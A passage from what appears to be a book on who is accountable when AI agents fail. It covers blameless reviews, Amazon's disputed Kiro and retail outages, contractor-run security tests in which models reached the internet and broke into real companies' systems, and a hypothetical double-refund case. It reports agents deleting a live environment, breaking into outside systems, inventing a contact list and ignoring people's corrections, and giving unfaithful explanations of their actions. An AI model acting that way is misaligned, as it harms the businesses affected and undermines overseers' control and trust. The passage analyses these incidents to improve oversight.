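Until then, a confession is best used as a lead. If the agent blames missing confirmations, the investigator can look up when the confirmations arrived and then run the replay with and without them. If the model repeats the refunds either way, its explanation was wrong. Software can help check claims about events. A detector that Yang and colleagues built caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample of reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

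### Blameless review

The people involved have information that no log contains. The support lead knows that two lists looked odd, and a builder knows that he skipped a test because the release was late. Neither will volunteer this if they may lose their job for it.

Software companies try to solve this with blameless review. In an earlier chapter also called *Postmortem Culture*, Google's reliability engineers define a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the causes and the follow-up work. In a blameless postmortem, reviewers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. The practice comes from health care and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal. The chapter argues that people who expect punishment will not report problems. It also advises companies to decide in advance which events require a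 review, such as any loss of data or a failure of monitoring. The double refund would qualify as a monitoring failure, since customers noticed it before the company did.

Google is confident that this culture has reduced its outages, but it gives no figures. The case of the erased servers is some evidence for this. When a similar incident occurred three years later, the repairs from the earlier review greatly reduced the extent of the damage.

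In a review, "the agent hallucinated" explains as little as "human error" and leads to equally weak fixes. Google gives "make humans less error-prone" as an example of a bad action item, because changing a system is more reliable than changing people. At the billing company, the equivalent would be adding a line to the agent's instructions telling it to be careful with refunds.

Accountability requires a named person to answer for what happened. Google's practice largely reconciles this with blameless review by naming who is responsible for each repair rather than who caused the fault. Each review and each action item has one owner. Each action item also has a priority, a tracking number and a result that someone can verify. An item for the billing company might read: "The payment service rejects a second refund on the same invoice. Head of platform, by Friday. Done when a second refund fails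 in staging."

The agent's owner owes the head of finance an explanation and a repair, but should not be penalized. The head of finance may keep the agent in drafting mode until the repair is finished and the check works. Some owners will feel punished by this, but the restriction applies to the agent.

### Where blamelessness runs out

The assumption of good intentions is usually right, and it is useful even when nobody can prove it, but it can be false. A builder might switch off the duplicate check to meet a deadline, knowing that it stopped a double payment the month before, and tell nobody. Someone might edit the log afterwards. These people did not do the right thing with the information they had. If a company treats them like the builder who never heard about the slow payment service, it is unfair to everyone who takes care.

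Repeated neglect is harder to judge. An owner who agreed to the same repair after two earlier incidents and never made it looks negligent, but Google suggests first asking whether repairs take too long to close and whether new features are taking priority over them. If she asked twice for an engineer and her manager refused both times, the manager has more to explain than she does. If she had the engineer, the time and the authority, and still did nothing, the company has no working conditions left to fix and has to deal with her conduct.

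To keep these exceptions narrow, the company should judge people by what they knew and did, not by the size of the loss. A builder who switches off the check on a night when nothing goes wrong is just as reckless as one who does it on the night of the double refund. Someone other than the reviewers should decide on any penalty, in a separate process. Otherwise every review will turn into a disciplinary hearing, and people will bring lawyers and withhold details. The company can't honestly promise immunity for everything found in the logs, so it should tell staff before an incident what immunity doesn't cover.

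### The December interruption at Amazon

How a company names the cause of a failure matters most when outsiders are watching. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tools had caused at least two outages at AWS, its cloud business. Amazon published an unusually sharp reply, and the two accounts still differ.

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, according to GeekWire, that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. Kiro selected "delete and recreate the environment" as the best course, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Several employees said it was the second disruption involving an AI tool in recent months, and Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* links Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon assistant, to these incidents. A senior AWS employee called the outages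 "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper's sources said the tools' output did not get the approval that human workers' changes usually need.

Amazon says the interruption resulted from "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. Amazon calls the interruption brief, without giving its length, and says no customer enquired about it. It attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role, the set of permissions an engineer works under, and argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default,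 and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon then introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

Amazon acknowledges the second event but disputes where it happened. It calls the claim that the event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere within Amazon.

Amazon does not deny that an AI tool was involved in the December outage, but it called this a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The dispute is about which of the agreed facts to call the cause.

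### The March outages at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a single week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. Amazon called a large group of engineers to a "deep dive" into the outages, according to a Financial Times report carried in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). According to the report, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents", listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards "are not yet fully established".

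According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. In internal documents that CNBC obtained, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

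Amazon replied that the meeting was a routine weekly review and that the incidents were unrelated. According to Amazon, only one involved an AI tool, and in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or affected AWS. Amazon also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions.

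Amazon denies having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Many later articles state the opposite as fact. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, says that the company "introduced additional senior-engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes" and does not mention the denial. Some of the confusion may come from mixing up the two disputes, because Amazon confirms that it introduced peer review at AWS after December.

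Treadwell's "controlled friction" doesn't necessarily contradict the denial. It could mean automated checks, or extra steps for every change to a critical system, whether or not AI was involved. An outsider can't tell without the full documents. The reason for the deletion is also unclear. Someone may have removed an embarrassing finding, or corrected a draft that blamed AI for unrelated incidents.

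### Testing "user error, not AI error"

Amazon's argument about the December interruption has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.
2. The same thing could have happened with any other tool, or by hand.
3. So the cause was user error and not AI error.

Nobody seems to dispute the first premise, but "user error" is an odd name for it. If the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known about them. The mistake then belongs to whoever configured the role, and at the billing company that would be the platform team.

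The second premise is true, but it concerns what *could* have happened, while Thompson's test for a cause depends on what *would* have happened otherwise. In this case, it depends on whether a person with the same role would have deleted the environment. Many engineers would try a smaller repair on a live system first, so if the Financial Times's sources are right, the agent's choice probably made a difference. This isn't certain, because deleting and recreating an environment is sometimes a routine repair, and Amazon has not published the task that Kiro was working on.

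Amazon blames the breadth of the agent's role, which implies that the agent could not have done this with a narrower one.

| | Broad role | Narrow role |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that chooses to delete | Interruption | No interruption |
| Person who chooses a smaller repair | No interruption | No interruption |

If the table is right, changing either the role or the agent's choice would have prevented the interruption, so both were causes, not just one of them. There was probably a further cause. If Kiro asks for authorisation by default, someone either authorised the deletion or had configured Kiro not to ask. Amazon's statements don't show which.

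A defender of Amazon could object that too many things count as causes under this test, since the interruption would not have happened without electricity either. An investigator therefore has to pick out the causes that someone could reasonably have changed, and where the change would prevent similar failures. The most unusual cause is not always the best one to fix. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a live system in one repair out of 100, and an engineer does so in one out of 1,000. Replacing the agent with an engineer would reduce the expected number of deletions over 1,000 repairs from ten to one. Narrowing the role so that neither could delete a live system would reduce it to zero. Amazon could therefore be right to start with the role even if the agent was ten times as likely as an engineer to do the damage.

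The label determines who has to act. The people who configure roles are responsible for fixing a "user error", while the team that builds Kiro is responsible for fixing an "AI error". Amazon employs both groups, but it also sells agentic tools to AWS customers, as GeekWire points out, and has a commercial reason to prefer "user error". The newspaper's sources were anonymous employees and may have had their own reasons to blame the tools.

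The March incident shows the same pattern. The tool would presumably have given better advice if the wiki had been up to date, and the bad advice would have done no harm if the engineer had been more sceptical. Amazon says that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. That explanation includes a real cause and a useful repair, but the error was related to AI, because the engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool.

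The test misleads when two faults are each enough to cause the harm, as with the excuse that someone else would have done it. Suppose the support lead's request named every customer twice and the model would have repeated the batch anyway. Customers would still receive two refunds if only the list or only the model were corrected, so changing one thing at a time would suggest that neither fault mattered. The investigator therefore also has to change both together, which shows that both need repair.

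### Investigators from outside

Almost everything the public knows about Amazon's two disputes comes from anonymous employees, leaked documents and the company's own statements. Amazon reviews incidents through an internal process called Correction of Error and posted an internal postmortem of the December interruption, according to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report. AWS publishes a full postmortem for only about one incident a year, according to The Stack. Amazon's version may be entirely accurate, but readers cannot check it.

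A company can let outsiders investigate a failure so that readers can compare its account with independent ones. In August 2026, OpenAI published a report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports on the incident.

Outside investigators depend on the company for records and may know little about its systems. A company that chooses and pays its investigators may also pick lenient ones. Their reports are more convincing if they state who selected the investigators, what the investigators could see, and whether the company could change the text.

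The billing company can investigate its $16,000 in duplicate refunds without a research institute, but the people closest to the error should not do it alone. Google warns that a single team writing its own review can easily overlook contributing factors, and recommends that other teams question the review. The builders may have skipped a test, and the head of finance may have written a policy with no nightly limit, so neither should lead the review. An engineer from another product could lead it, provided that she can read the full log and not just extracts the builders select.

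## Where engineering ownership ends

Suppose the review finds that the builders tested the billing agent well, but the vendor replaced the model two days before the double refund. Suppose it also finds that the operations director had told the support team to send every refund through the agent by the end of the quarter. The builders' lead engineer can explain how she configured and tested the agent, but it would be odd to ask her to justify the vendor's timing or the director's deadline.

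The argument for limiting engineers' accountability starts from Matthias's principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, which includes knowing the relevant facts. Engineers usually control an agent's configuration, tools, credentials and tests, but often not the model, the business goal, the pace of adoption or the agents that other departments deploy. So they should answer for the configuration and access, and somebody else should answer for the rest.

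Control and foresight don't always go together, and what an engineer owes depends on which of them she had.

| | She could have foreseen the failure | She could not have foreseen it |
|---|---|---|
| She controlled the cause | She explains and repairs it, and may be at fault | She explains and repairs it, without blame |
| Someone else controlled the cause | She should have warned that person | She tells the review what she knows |

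Engineers who invoke the limit on their ownership are most likely to forget the duty to warn. If the lead engineer knows that the payment service slows down on Sunday evenings, and the director schedules the first full batch for a Sunday, she has to tell him about the slowdown. Once she has, the decision is his. If she doesn't, she is accountable for failing to warn him, but not for the schedule.

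An engineer in a small company has some influence over almost everything, so "control" also needs a practical definition. A reasonable one is that she controls whatever she could have changed without anyone else's agreement. She could have added a test for slow confirmations on her own, but she could only have argued against the deadline.

### The case for strict ownership

Some managers would reject any such limit, because strict ownership gives engineers a reason to refuse unsafe deployments. If the lead engineer must answer for whatever the agent does, she won't connect it to a payment service that accepts duplicates. If she can say afterwards that the director set the deadline, she may connect it anyway and record her doubts in an email. Builders are often the only people who can see that a deployment is unsafe, and they are well placed to delay it. Engineers in other fields accept a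 similar burden. In the United States, a licensed engineer must seal the plans for many kinds of structure and can lose the licence over a negligent design.

The seal works because the engineer can withhold it and the client can't lawfully build without it. A software engineer who refuses to connect a refund tool seldom has that power. Her manager can give the job to a colleague and give her a worse review for being difficult, and the tool still goes live. When engineers aren't allowed to refuse, strict ownership changes who gets blamed but doesn't change the deployment.

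The pressure to deploy often comes from the top. In the IBM survey of technology executives, 80% said their chief executive had directly mandated AI transformation, while only 11% felt fully prepared for the number of agents they expected within a year, according to HRD's *Many companies bypassing IT to adopt AI*. The survey didn't measure how often engineers refuse. But when the chief executive has ordered a deployment, a refusal from an engineer several levels down is unlikely to stop it unless the company has decided beforehand that such a refusal should.

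A company that wants the benefit of strict ownership therefore has to let engineers refuse a deployment. At the billing company, the lead engineer could refuse in writing, naming the risk and what would remove it, and the deployment would wait. Only the operations director could overrule her, also in writing, and he would then answer for the risk she had named. She would still answer for the quality of everything else she built. Engineers who can stop projects may stop too many, and the director needs a quick way to decide. If he has overruled every refusal in a year, or if nobody has refused anything, engineers probably don't believe they can refuse.

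### A vendor changes the model

A change of model can alter a product familiar to its users. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 update to Replika, a companion chatbot, that changed the underlying language model and added safeguards against erotic role play. The update reportedly left many users devastated, and one compared it to a partner being "lobotomized". At the billing company, the effect of a model change would be less personal, such as a batch of refunds going out twice.

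When a vendor runs the agent or its model, Reid and colleagues regard the vendor and the organisation as jointly deploying one agent. The organisation has authority over the whole system but doesn't implement every control itself. This fairly describes the lead engineer's position. Although she can't predict how a new model will handle a slow payment service, she can predict that the model will change, because vendors regularly retire old versions.

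She is accountable for what she could predict. She should pin the model version if the vendor allows it, run the full tests before moving to a new one, and return the agent to a more restricted stage when the model changes. She should also run a few known cases in staging every morning to catch changes the vendor didn't announce. If the vendor alters a model without changing its name and the morning's cases all pass, she has done what she could, since a few cases will usually miss a fault that appears once in 50 runs. The agent's owner still has to explain the double refund and arrange the repair, and the vendor has to explain why it gave no notice.

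Sometimes the vendor gives too little notice. If it withdraws the old version in two weeks and a proper trial takes six, the company has to choose between running a poorly tested agent and issuing refunds by hand for a month. That is a business decision for the owner and the operations director. The engineer is responsible for telling them plainly what two weeks of testing could not cover.

### An 80% target

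Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and tracked adoption closely, Engadget reports. The Miami Herald describes the goal more broadly, as weekly use of AI by developers. Management also influenced which tool developers used. An internal memo said Amazon did not plan to support more AI development tools from other companies, Reuters reports in *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025).

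Amazon also had a leaderboard, KiroRank, that ranked employees by how much they used AI. Some told 404 Media that they had cheated to climb it, including one whose managers had said the employee wasn't using AI enough. Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May 2026, saying it had achieved its purpose, and began counting AI-assisted code that ships instead. Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to a Business Insider report cited by the Miami Herald. Amazon has since let its engineers use other companies' coding agents, though a spokesperson said 83% of the engineers relied on Kiro, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*.

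No public evidence shows that the weekly usage target contributed to the December interruption, in which Kiro reportedly deleted a live environment. Developers could meet the target by asking Kiro to explain a function, without letting it change production. But a usage ranking does give people a reason to hand the agent work they would otherwise do themselves. Managers who introduce one should answer for that, and for whether reviewers, tests and safeguards increased along with use.

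A target can increase the number of errors an agent makes even when the engineering stays the same. Suppose the billing company issues 2,000 refunds a month and the agent handles 20% of them with an error rate of 1%, so it makes 400 × 0.01 = 4 wrong refunds. The operations director then sets a target of 80%. At the same error rate, the agent makes 1,600 × 0.01 = 16 wrong refunds. The extra 12 come from the target, leaving aside the mistakes that clerks would have made on the same refunds.

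Now suppose that in the same month a careless change by the builders doubles the error rate to 2%. The agent makes 1,600 × 0.02 = 32 mistakes. Four would have happened anyway, 12 come from the higher volume alone, and 4 come from the careless change alone. The other 12 required both the higher volume and the careless change. The director and the lead engineer share responsibility for those 12, and each should repair the part they control rather than spend time trying to divide the mistakes exactly.

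If the builders told the director that the agent was ready for only 20% of refunds, he has more to explain. The builders have more to explain if he asked them whether it could handle 80% and they said yes without testing it.

### Agents that IT never approved

An agent can also enter a company without going through engineering. In May 2026, Censuswide surveyed 1,001 US IT decision-makers for Workato, including 251 chief information officers. All were vice-presidents or above at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* reports that three in four expected IT leaders to be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. That was more than twice the share who expected the vendor to be blamed. Yet business units and individual employees had deployed about a third of the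 agents without IT oversight.

Nearly a quarter of the respondents said people would expect them to resign or step aside after a serious public incident, and almost two-thirds thought their own company would have one within 18 months.

Workato sells a platform for controlling what agents do in company systems, so it benefits if IT leaders are worried. The survey also records only what they expect to happen. The one-third figure is especially uncertain because it is IT executives' estimate of the share of agents that IT doesn't oversee. Six in ten also agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use, which suggests that "approved" and "overseen" mean different things in these companies or that nobody has counted.

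Still, the mismatch between blame and control is plausible, and it is unfair by the control-and-foresight argument. If the billing company's sales team connects an agent to the customer database using a salesperson's login, the head of sales chose to deploy it and should answer for what it does. The head of the platform team should answer only for why a salesperson's login could read the whole database. If someone in sales exports a customer list and uploads it to an outside service, the platform team could have limited the export but has no control over the service's agent.

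IT leaders do have a duty to warn, because the spread of these agents is foreseeable. In the Workato survey, nearly half of IT leaders had raised the subject with their board. They should also look at why departments avoid IT. If approval for a simple agent takes four months, the sales team will probably find another way, and the people who run the approval process are accountable for the delay.

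### A contractor misconfigures a test

In 2026, several AI companies learned that models being tested had reached the internet and entered the systems of real companies. The tests involved Irregular, a firm that runs security evaluations. The AI companies assigned responsibility differently.

A Meta spokesperson said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the contractor, had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces from CNN. Meta told the BBC that it was investigating and would publish more once it had established the facts, according to *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026).

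Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames the incidents on a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and says that neither party knew the machines had internet access. It lists checks that could have helped, including testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs in real time and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, though it says that one model's behaviour fell short and needs more training. The company wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and promised wider monitoring, better tools for investigation and more rigorous checks on its vendors.

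Google emphasised that its model had stopped. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said Google had made sure the three affected companies knew about the incidents and had worked with its "training partner" on changes the partner has now made to its testing (Financial Express, *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*). A spokesperson said Google also notified authorities (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Google had not announced the incidents because it believed its safety measures had worked. Irregular said that "all known issues on our end were remedied and resolved weeks ago" (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

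Some of the contrast may come from timing. Meta was answering reporters as the news broke, Anthropic had spent a week going through its records, and Google was confirming a newspaper report four months after the tests. Even so, Anthropic's account is the most useful of the three for deciding who should do what, because it separates the faulty setup from the checks that Anthropic itself could have made. Meta's statement may be accurate, but it leaves open whether anyone at Meta could have noticed the problem. Google's point that the model stopped is about what happened after the break-in and doesn't explain why the internet was reachable.

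A company that hires a contractor still controls at least the choice of contractor, the instructions and the acceptance check. When a test depends on a machine being offline, an engineer can check this by trying to open a web page from the machine before the test starts. If the machine belongs to the contractor and she can't access it, she can require the contractor to show her the same check.

Suppose the billing company hires a firm to attack its agent in a copy of the system with the payment service disconnected. The firm leaves the service connected, and 30 customers receive money they aren't owed. The firm is accountable to the company for leaving it connected, even though the lead engineer who commissioned the test had no proof that the service was off. She is accountable for starting the test without that proof, and the firm's error doesn't excuse her if a five-minute check would have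 caught it.

### One agent sets off another

Suppose the sales team's agent writes in a customer's record, "Agreed 20% off, backdated to June". No one had agreed to this. The agent misread an email in which a salesperson said she would ask about a discount. The billing agent reads the note overnight and refunds the difference. The people who built the billing agent didn't configure the sales agent, may not have known it existed, and tested their own agent on notes written by people.

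Errors pass easily between agents. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share files and a group chat. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

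The second agent cannot be relied on to catch the first one's mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They also cite a study of agents working in sequence, in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, including its actions, the business process it carries out and its guardrails. By that standard, the owner of the sales agent answers for the false note. The billing agent's owner and builders answer for letting it accept a free-text note as authority to pay. They couldn't control what the sales agent wrote, but they could have decided what their own agent would act on. For example, they could have required a form with the customer number, the discount, the start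 date and a link to the signed agreement, and had ordinary software stop the refund if the link was missing.

That settles most cases but not all. Reid and colleagues distinguish failures with incomplete records, failures with complete records but a decisive step that is hard to identify, and failures with no decisive step. In the last kind, every agent did something reasonable and the harm came from the combination of their actions. For example, a sales agent might offer a discount to any customer who complains about a bill, while a billing agent corrects each bill to match the latest discount and notifies the customer. Some customers would then complain about the correction and get another discount. Prices could drift down for weeks, even though each team can show that its agent followed its instructions.

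No engineer on either team controlled the loop, so the problem of many hands returns. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching accountability to roles in advance, without waiting to find one decisive actor. Both agents belong to the same company, so somebody has authority over both teams, in this case the operations director. He should approve any connection between two agents that can affect payments, and he should answer for how they behave together. The engineers are responsible for telling him that the connection exists.

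### What outsiders may demand

The engineers' limit described so far covers accountability within the company, such as the owner's to the head of finance or an engineer's to a review. It doesn't apply to the company's accountability to its customers, courts and legislators, because outsiders can't know who did what inside the company.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest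 and fees. Gabriel and colleagues use the ruling to highlight the liabilities that companies may face when they hand tasks to AI agents.

The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But a company whose agent pays out money has even less room to argue that the agent acted independently. The tribunal also didn't need to ask which engineer had connected the chatbot, or whether anyone at Air Canada had tested it carelessly.

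Legislators also put their questions to the company. At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October 2026, an OpenAI executive answered for the company's response to the breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In the United States, a senator wrote in a letter about the Meta incident that "misconfigurations" with testing partners are "unacceptable" when the stakes are this high (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Meta had attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular, but legislators treat that as part of how Meta arranged its tests.

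Internal and external accountability can interfere with each other. A company that tells the public "our contractor did this" is using an internal finding as an external excuse. The reverse happens when a company pays a large claim and its managers conclude that some engineer must have been negligent. The ruling against Air Canada established only that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over what its chatbot told customers. It did not settle who, if anyone, should be held accountable within the company.

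A serious failure usually reaches the top of the company. In September 2026, Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf for IBM, which sells AI consulting. Four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Market Business News reports that 40% of those organisations changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. The other 60% may have repaired the software or retrained staff without changing policy. Boards that hear about incidents are the natural place to ask about causes outside engineering, such as a target or a deadline.

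### What contracts and employment law leave with the company

The company that has compensated its customers may want to recover the money from its vendor. In the United States, businesses are largely free to divide such risks by contract, and vendors write the standard terms. Under these terms, the vendor commonly supplies the service "as is", makes the customer responsible for checking its output and excludes liability for lost profits. Vendors often also cap their total liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the billing company pays its model vendor $500 a month, that cap is $6,000, well short of $16,000 in duplicate refunds. To recover anything under the contract, the company would first have to show that the vendor broke it.

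English law gives customers somewhat more protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier using its own standard terms can generally limit its liability only if the limit is reasonable. But courts tend to assume that two businesses understood what they signed. So in both countries, the company that deployed an agent will usually bear most of the loss from the agent's mistakes.

A small customer is unlikely to win a higher liability cap, but it may be able to get thirty days' notice of a model change, the right to stay on the old version during that time, and access to the vendor's logs after a failure. These terms would let the lead engineer foresee and control more, and would probably help the billing company more than the right to claim another $10,000.

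The company also usually can't pass the loss to the engineer. In California, an employer is liable to outsiders for harm that employees wrongfully cause within the scope of their work. Section 2802 of the state's Labor Code also requires employers to cover losses that employees necessarily incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs. An engineer who makes an ordinary mistake therefore shouldn't have to pay for it. She can still lose her job, because employment in California is "at will" by default, meaning that the employer can generally dismiss her without proving fault. Fair treatment after an incident therefore depends largely on the company's own rules.

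German labour courts divide a loss caused by an employee between the employee and the employer, on grounds similar to the control-and-foresight argument. An employee who was slightly negligent pays the employer nothing. If the negligence was ordinary, the courts split the loss according to the circumstances, including how risky the work was. An employee who was grossly negligent or acted deliberately usually bears most or all of the loss. The courts reason partly that the employer organises the work and chooses its risks, and the operations director should answer for his target for the same reason.

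### The boundary for the billing agent

The earlier responsibility table covered ordinary decisions about the billing agent, and the next one adds decisions at the edge of engineering. In most rows, the same person makes the decision and is accountable for it. When an outsider makes the decision, the company has to name someone inside the company who is accountable for preparing for it, because the head of finance can't call the vendor in to explain.

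| Matter | Who decides it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration, tools and tests | Builders' lead engineer | Builders' lead engineer |
| A change to the model | The vendor | The vendor for the change and the notice it gave; the lead engineer for retesting |
| The share of refunds that go through the agent | Operations director | Operations director |
| Going live despite an engineer's written refusal | Operations director | Operations director, for the risk that the engineer named |
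| An agent that the sales team deploys by itself | Head of sales | Head of sales; the head of the platform team for any access that was too broad |
| A security test by a contractor | Lead engineer, who commissions it | The contractor for its setup; the lead engineer for checking it before the start |
| What the billing agent accepts from other agents | Billing operations manager (the agent's owner) | Billing operations manager |
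| A connection between two teams' agents | Operations director | Operations director; each agent's owner for telling him about it |
| Repayment and compensation for customers | Head of finance | The company, through its chief executive |
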